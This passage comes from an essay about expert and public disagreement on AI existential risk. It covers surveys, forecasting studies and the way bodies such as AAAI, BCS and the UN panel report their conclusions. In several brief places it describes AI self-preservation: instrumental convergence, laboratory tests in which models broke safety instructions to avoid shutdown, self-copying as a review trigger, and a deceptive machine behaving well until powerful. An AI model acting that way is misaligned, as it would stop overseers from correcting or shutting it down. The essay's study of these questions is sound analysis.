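| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 76% | 24% |
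| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Very or extremely concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |

These results fit the deficit model badly. If the public feared AI out of ignorance, people who understand it would see much less risk, but on several of the risks they don't. A likelier explanation for the gap is that the experts expect to gain from AI and most other people don't, and giving the public more facts would do little to change that.

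Many researchers nevertheless hold the deficit model. In the AI Impacts survey, 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL team's first report on its survey, also found that researchers tend to think of the public this way.

Researchers' views also differ by employer. In the UCL survey, those in companies were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI risks. McClain and colleagues found that 60 per cent of university experts lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of company experts. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but they also have more to lose from public alarm. The surveys can't separate these explanations,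 so a sceptic has good reason to mention her employer when she reassures people.

Most Americans are now worried about AI. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Britain, *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people, in which seven in ten worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI. According to King's, a majority also wanted close regulation of AI companies even if that slowed development.

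A question about what "most worries you" picks up only people's greatest worry, while people can say they are "somewhat concerned" about something that worries them only a little. Many of the 73 per cent may think extinction unlikely and care far more about their jobs, which would fit the headline experiments, where people rated immediate harms as more likely. But most adults share the fear to some degree, so a scientist who rejects it is disagreeing with a large part of the public as well as with many of her colleagues.

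### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Researchers who worry about AI sometimes also complain of ignorance, saying that sceptics have never read the case for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated this by emailing 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, two thirds were academics and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

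Of the respondents, 77 per cent said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought such risks were overstated and 42 per cent thought AI that outperforms humans was too far away to worry about.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard the name. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.) Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with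 41 per cent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Safety researchers know the field's vocabulary and are worried about AI, so a few of them in a small sample could produce much of that correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject.

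Some respondents who didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" were probably familiar with the idea. Just over half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation, which is a large part of what the term means.

Field's own experiment also counts against ignorance as the main cause. Respondents read one of four short texts, including a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction, and then rated the same statements again. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the reading had any effect. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey. Still, explaining scientists' scepticism by ignorance applies the deficit model to them, and that explanation needs better evidence than this experiment provides.

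The figures about switching AI off have a practical use. A sceptic who argues that we could switch AI off should know that safety researchers have published objections to that argument, and she should say why those objections don't persuade her.

### A tournament and a collaboration

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting near-term events. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

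The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while the median AI expert's was 3 per cent. In a related test, college graduates estimated the risk from AI as nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning. Nobody knows which of the two sets of answers is closer to the truth.

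In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's shorter-term forecasts whose outcomes were known. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025; superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across all the tournament's subjects, though, neither group was clearly more accurate. The errors on AI are a reason to distrust sceptics whose arguments rely on slow progress, but not those whose arguments rely on methods of controlling AI.

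In April and May 2023 the institute then ran a more intensive study, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose eleven specialists who were very worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent many hours reading and discussing one another's arguments with a moderator.

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
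|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate fell from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. The journalist Dylan Matthews reasonably concluded that neither side had lacked information or exposure to the other's views, since correcting either problem should have changed the estimates more.

The organisers also tested whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. They looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to one of these top questions to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1 point. Their short-term expectations therefore explained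 little of the disagreement.

Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. The sceptics expected change to be slow enough for people to react, while the worried group thought building very powerful AI would probably lead to disaster. The groups also differed in how they judged arguments in general. The sceptics gave more weight to how rarely such catastrophes have happened, and the worried group were more willing to trust a long chain of reasoning about something new. Each side therefore thought the other had the burden of proof, and new facts about AI are unlikely to settle that.

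The groups were close on one point. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this one of the most thought-provoking results. Much of the disagreement was about when such harms might happen. People who call themselves sceptics may think AI could never escape human control or that it might in 300 years, and a critic would answer those two views quite differently.

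The study had only twenty-two participants, whom the institute picked because they disagreed so strongly. Most of the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters rather than AI scientists, who might be harder to persuade because they have careers and reputations in the field to protect. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), has a suitably modest subtitle that refers to "exploring the limits" of the method.

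*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a newer project, tracks over time what experts expect of AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Arvind Narayanan is a coauthor, and a record of dated forecasts could show how well events fit his "normal technology" thesis and whether experts change their minds when events contradict their forecasts.

### Events for the public

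People without settled views are easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to about 180 people at Harvard. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a questionnaire both before and after the event.

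The average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The change depended on how much people already knew about the subject, by their own account:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
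| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The 20 per cent in the last row is two people, so it doesn't show that experts found the talk unconvincing. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and the speaker helped to write the study. Strikingly, newcomers became more confident as well as more worried after about an hour in which the only guest argued for one side. Kestin raised counterarguments, but an informed sceptic on the stage would have defended them. Sceptics who decline such invitations because they think debate misleads audiences should consider that the event may go ahead without them.

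A lecture of this kind differs from a public deliberation such as a citizens' jury, and deliberations about losing control of advanced AI are still rare. Britain's Public Voices in AI project, which ran in 2024 and 2025 and included the UCL survey, had a broader aim. According to UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society*, the project reviewed what was known about public views of AI, filled some of the gaps, and produced resources to help others include the public.

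AI companies have experimented with public participation too, but *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial laboratories, found that their piecemeal approach gave participants "no decision-making power". Researchers may not see this as a problem. *Visions, values, voices* reports that they want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after scientists have chosen what to work on. When the UCL team asked for their greatest worries, 0.1 per cent of answers were about a lack of public involvement.

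Bao found that scientists who read social science research on AI were more likely to want citizens and users to have a say in regulating it. Reading may have changed their minds, or scientists who already favoured public involvement may have been more likely to read such work.

### What this means for the three duties

A sceptic who cites any of these surveys still has to give her own argument, because the respondents gave opinions without having to defend them. A writer can also make researchers look calm or frightened by choosing which question to quote, so a sceptic who cites the UCL result owes her readers the AI Impacts result as well. The collaboration suggests that she should also give a period of years. "Unlikely this century" and "unlikely ever" are different forecasts, and if she only calls the danger remote, readers can't tell which one she means.

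Many hours of good discussion barely moved people who had already made up their minds, so the hope of converting critics is a weak reason to answer them. The discussion did show that the two groups disagreed mainly about the more distant future and about what counts as good evidence, which nobody could have learned from their forecasts of 20% and 0.12% alone. Ministers, journalists and students who have not yet taken a side can use that information. The finding also suggests a reasonable limit on the duty to engage. Once a sceptic and her critic have identified and published the assumption they disagree about, further exchanges are unlikely to achieve much.

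There is less evidence about including the public. The researchers in Carrier and Gartzlaff's interviews feared that lay people would pull science in foolish directions. That fear is less plausible for AI, where the public's main worries closely resemble researchers' own. Nobody has yet shown that public involvement leads to better choices about which AI risks to study. A fair test would recruit people at random, let them question a sceptic and a worried researcher at equal length, and give them a real decision to influence, such as how a funder divides its money.

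## What an expert body should publish when it rejects a long-term risk

Few ministers or journalists read surveys of AI researchers closely. They are more likely to hear that a learned society or official panel has looked into a danger, and to take its conclusion as the view of the whole profession. An expert body's dismissal therefore carries more weight than a single scientist's, and it can hide disagreement among researchers.

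Suppose fifteen members of a panel of twenty-five put the chance of losing control of AI at 1 per cent and the other ten put it at 10 per cent. The chairs could truthfully report that members were sceptical overall, since everyone thought it unlikely, but few readers would guess that ten members had put the chance as high as 10 per cent. The chairs of the 2009 AAAI panel did something similar when they reported "overall skepticism" and left out David McAllester's disagreement.

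An expert body also has less excuse than an individual for not explaining why it rejects a risk. It usually has staff, a website and future members who can return to the question. Once it has published its conclusion, its members may feel they no longer need to explain their own views, so if the body gives no reasons, perhaps nobody will.

### Five checks

The duties to explain, engage and include suggest five checks on what a body has published:

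1. Has it given its reasons, in enough detail for an outside specialist to dispute one step and accept the rest?
2. Has it recorded the views of members who disagreed, and roughly how many there were?
3. Did it hear informed critics and answer their main arguments?
4. Did members of the public help to choose the questions?
5. Has it set a date, or named an event, that will make it look again?

The last check is based on responsiveness, which includes changing course when knowledge changes. The five checks show only how much reason outsiders have to rely on a body's conclusion. A body that passes them all could still conclude that the danger is negligible, and its conclusion could be right even if it failed every check.

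These duties apply in full only to a body that has made a judgement about the risk. A society that publishes advice on hospital software has no duty to publish a view on human extinction.

### Which bodies rejected the danger

On 7 June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, BCS, the British computing society, began inviting people to sign a letter that rejected that risk outright. The letter has three sentences. The first begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and goes on to predict that AI will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about it. Many people who fear extinction would accept that prediction. The other two sentences are about Britain's chance to lead the world in professional standards.

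Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,370 people, including company founders, chief executives and academics, had signed the letter by the time BCS published it in July. In the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the letter showed that Britain's technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords".

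The first report of the One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), the Stanford project that Eric Horvitz set up after the AAAI panel, was more limited. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future. They looked ahead only to 2030, so nobody can fairly cite this finding about the rest of the century. But they also made a much larger claim, with no time limit, when they suggested that superhuman robots were probably impossible.

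Horvitz had kept the question more open when he planned the study, which could have ended in reassurance or a warning under his design. His 2014 memo listed loss of control as one of eighteen topics. He thought research might calm people either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding policies that made them less likely.

AAAI's leaders neither endorsed nor rejected the concern that AI could cause human extinction. In April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, nineteen of AAAI's past, present and future presidents signed a letter offering "a balanced perspective". They listed errors, bias, privacy, malicious use and jobs as concerns. About the more distant future, they said only that researchers should study "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI".

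Seven of the nineteen signatories, including Horvitz and Bart Selman, had sat on the 2009 panel. Their letter neither repeats nor withdraws the panel's view that radical outcomes were unlikely. The signatories may have disagreed, and some had probably changed their minds, since Horvitz and Selman sounded less sure by about 2014. A sentence on where they now stood would have helped anyone who had relied on the 2009 report.

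AAAI's next presidential panel, led by Francesca Rossi of IBM, published its report in March 2025. The chapter on ethics and safety treats loss of control as a serious possibility and lists, among its open research questions, what the early warning signs "that AI systems are escaping human control" might be. So only the BCS letter, of these five documents, dismissed long-term risk altogether. The 2016 report dismissed the idea of an imminent threat and, almost in passing, the idea of superhuman robots.

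### What 76 per cent of researchers doubted

Many people have nevertheless heard the 2025 report described as sceptical because of one result from its accompanying survey. TechSpot reported that 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought adding more computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

This result concerns one route to general intelligence. A researcher could doubt scaling and still expect somebody to find another route within five years, or think that systems well short of general intelligence could escape control. Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the chapter on ethics and safety, is among the best-known researchers who worry about AI, and TechSpot quotes him criticising the vast investments in scaling. Most respondents were sceptical about scaling, but they were not indifferent to risk. Van der Weij notes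 in a post on the forum LessWrong that 77 per cent, when asked to choose, put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly.

The sample also calls for caution, because about two thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities, a fifth were students, and all had chosen to take part. Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent answered the ones on robots and other AI with a physical body. The percentages in the ethics and safety chapter are consistent with a group of about 160 people, so the 76 per cent probably comes from fewer than 475 researchers.

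The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since then. Developers have added new training methods and now let models compute for longer before answering. The researchers who doubted pure scaling may have been right, but progress has still been fast.

### Reasons, dissent and critics

The table applies the checks to the three documents that assessed long-term risk in some way.

| Check | AI100, 2016 | BCS, 2023 | AAAI, 2025 |
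|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable reasons | One, stated briefly | None for the main claim | Yes, mostly on the side of concern |
| Minority views | None recorded | Only supporters signed | Both camps described, members' survey answers published |
| Critics heard and answered | They replied afterwards | Not in the letter | A leading critic co-chaired the chapter |
| Public helped choose questions | No | No | No, though AAAI surveyed researchers |
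| Review | Every five years | None announced | No fixed schedule |

BCS did argue for its position outside the letter. According to AI Magazine's *Chartered Institute for IT declare AI as a “force for good”*, the society thought that trying to halt AI would fail and would give bad actors an advantage, and that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. These are sensible objections to a pause, but they don't support the letter's first sentence, because a technology can be both dangerous and impossible to halt. Parmar's reference to robot overlords doesn't support it either, since few informed critics are worried about evil robots.

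An open letter is also a poor way to record dissent. Readers can see who signed BCS's *The future of AI*, including Max Bramer, who chaired the society's specialist group on AI, but not how many people read the invitation and declined, or why. A society with tens of thousands of members could collect 1,370 signatures for a view that most members reject.

In 2016 the criticism came after publication. A magazine article reposted by the website gotcha! quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, who called the claim about superhuman robots controversial and said that some AI researchers thought it too pessimistic. Russell agreed that AI was not an imminent threat but questioned whether the report was too rosy. Because the panel had made specific claims, both could name the sentence they objected to, which critics of the 2009 panel could not do.

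The 2025 panel included critics. Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who disagree about nearly everything to do with superintelligence, were both members, as were seven people from the 2009 panel. Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the ethics and safety chapter. They set out the case for concern in steps, from badly specified objectives to machines that preserve themselves and acquire resources. They also report the suspicion that companies talk up extreme outcomes for their own benefit, and question whether companies gain from doing so.

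The 2025 AAAI panel also examined its own profession, which the 2009 panel had not done. Conitzer and Russell write that after several periods when AI failed to live up to its promises and other computer scientists looked down on it, the community "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future". Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. If that history is right, some researchers were silent about long-term risk out of professional habit rather than considered judgement, which is what reflexivity is meant to bring out.

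The chapter is less fair to sceptics than it could be. It attributes their reluctance to the field's history and to distrust of companies, but says little about technical reasons for doubt, such as limits on self-improvement or ordinary engineering controls. Brooks could have supplied a page of these. The panel also describes its findings as its members' opinions, but doesn't say which members hold which.

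None of the three bodies let the public help choose the questions. AAAI came closest with its survey, but the respondents were researchers and students. In the 2023 letter, AAAI's leaders wrote that they wanted to involve "the public at large" and asked civil society organisations to give their views. This improves on the 2009 proposal to educate outsiders, but they did not say how members of the public would take part. Public anxiety has had some indirect influence, since it led to the 2009 panel and was part of the reason Horvitz put loss of control on his list. A learned society could involve the public more directly and cheaply by asking a few dozen randomly chosen people what they want to know before its experts draw up the chapters.

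### The 2009 premise

The chairs of the 2009 panel described AI's progress as gradual and somewhat disappointing, but set no date for checking whether this was still true.

It is plainly false now. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, wrote in its first report that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Ballon (2026), in an article about Yolanda Gil, a former AAAI president who chairs Stanford's annual AI Index, writes that AI is advancing "faster than almost anyone predicted". As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous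 open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Despite fast progress, the panel could still be right about some of what it doubted. AI now does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, which is how I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would begin, but nobody knows whether this process will keep accelerating. The third AI100 report, published in November 2026, gives a reason for doubt. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, its panel thinks that scaling is running short of new high-quality data and that computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. But it also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to drive the next phase, and AI may be able to help with those.

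Large-scale loss of control has not happened, so the panel's doubts about it have held so far. The UN panel does report that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". These tests show that a model will sometimes resist shutdown in situations researchers designed, which is far from showing that it could defeat a company or government trying to switch it off.

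The panel gave neither a reason for its comfort in 2009 nor a time frame, so nobody can say whether events have refuted its view. Anyone who shared that comfort because AI was progressing slowly needs a different reason today. Those who expected controls to work can still argue for that view, though it is harder to defend than it was then.

### Choosing a date or a trigger

According to AI100, a panel returns to the study's standing questions every five years. The third panel, twelve experts led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, seems to have taken this seriously. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that runs the study, says the panel found that the technology "has outrun both expectations and governance", presumably including some expectations of earlier panels.

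Five years between reports is now too long. The third panel ended its twelve takeaways by warning, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." The study's standing committee could act sooner, because Horvitz's plan lets it commission special studies between the regular ones. AAAI depends on each president to start a panel, and sixteen years passed between the 2009 report and the next one. AAAI has at least kept the discussion going since. In December 2025 AIhub published the first of a series of video discussions of the new report, on general intelligence.

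An event can prompt a review before the scheduled date, if the body describes the event precisely. The 2016 panel's reason came close to describing one, since it implied that machines with self-sustaining long-term goals would be a cause for concern. But today's agents plan and act for hours towards goals that users give them, and a sceptic and a worried researcher will disagree about whether those goals are "self-sustaining". A better trigger would be an event that independent testers could report, such as an AI system copying itself to another computer and avoiding shutdown without being told to do either.

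The event also has to come early enough for policymakers to act on it, so a promise to reconsider once people have lost control of an AI system is of little use. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act, but it may be too late by the time they have it.

### Two bodies that had to include both sides

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, so its writers could not simply leave out views they disliked. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning and one of the most prominent scientists who worry that AI could cause human extinction, which gave sceptics a reason to watch the report closely.

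The first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe. The contributors also stated that they still disagreed on questions both major and minor. The second edition, published in February 2026, concludes that current systems lack the abilities that loss of control would require but are improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It lists gaps in the evidence alongside what researchers know. At a session on the report that month, covered in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio acknowledged deep uncertainty and called the rapid rise of autonomous agents an important new risk because people oversee them less.

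A sceptic could accept nearly all of this. The report separates what systems do now from what they might do later, and most of the disagreement is about the latter. Its weakness is that it presents a range of opinion, which can't substitute for an argument. Readers learn that some experts consider loss of control implausible, but they get much less help in judging whether those experts are right.

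The UN panel has a broader membership and a more explicit mandate, which is to document "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements". Its 40 members serve until February 2029, and it is to report every year, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The United Nations (2026) announced that the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

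That preliminary report is closer to a warning than a dismissal, but the same checks should apply to it. It does well on reasons, because it cites a source for most of its findings, and on review, because the panel promises updates through the year and acknowledges that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision". It does less well on dissent. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that they were not unanimous, and no member has to endorse every point. Readers can tell that there was some disagreement, but not how many members had doubts about the statement that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", or why. Leaving this out is as unfair as it would be for a sceptical panel to hide the views of a worried minority.

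### Objections to the checks

Public alarm spreads quickly, and a society that takes nine months to prepare a careful answer to a frightening headline may find that the public has already made up its mind. BCS took six weeks from its first invitation to publication, while Rossi's panel worked from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. The chairs of the 2009 panel promised a full report but apparently never produced one.

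A body can deal with this by publishing in stages. The UN panel released a preliminary report within five months of its members' appointment, and will follow it with short briefs and a longer assessment. The first publication can be very short. BCS could have used two more paragraphs in its letter to explain why AI was not an existential threat. If its leaders could not have written those paragraphs in six weeks, they were not ready to make the claim.

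Publishing dissent can muddle an expert body's message. The AAAI chairs wanted their report to be crisp and digestible, and a public body has good reasons to want that, because ministers remember one sentence and opponents will quote any dissent as proof that the experts are divided. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz raised the related worry that anxiety about losing control might slow or stop beneficial research. If a panel's members are 95 per cent sure that a danger is imaginary, a page of minority opinion may leave readers thinking the odds are even.

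A supreme court publishes its ruling and, separately, the dissenting opinions, with the number of judges on each side. Readers know who won, and lawyers can study the dissent in case the court later changes its mind. An expert body can do the same by putting its conclusion in the first line and stating how many members rejected it. If only one member in twenty disagreed, that figure will reassure people more than the word "overall" does. If ten in twenty-five disagreed, stating the conclusion without the count would mislead people who rely on it.

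A body that promises to answer critics and consult the public risks capture, because it may hear mainly from people with time and money. Campaign groups can organise thousands of comments, and AI companies can afford to send experts to every meeting. In the SPICE project, organised groups demanded cancellation, while most of the people in discussion workshops would have let the test go ahead.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change faces this problem and shows that a body can manage it. The panel has to respond to every comment from reviewers, and it publishes the comments with the responses, so anyone can see what a lobby asked for and whether it got it. Its 2021 report on climate science drew more than 78,000 comments. No learned society in computing has the staff to handle that many, and it would be foolish to demand it of one.

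A smaller body can answer each argument once instead of replying to every letter. If many people object that a deceptive machine would behave well until it was powerful, the panel can give them all the same answer. It can also ask commenters to disclose who pays them, and choose members of the public by lot, which makes it hard for any campaign to fill the room with its supporters. This would still take some money and several months of work. AAAI has shown that it can find both, since it organised two dozen researchers and a survey for the 2025 report.
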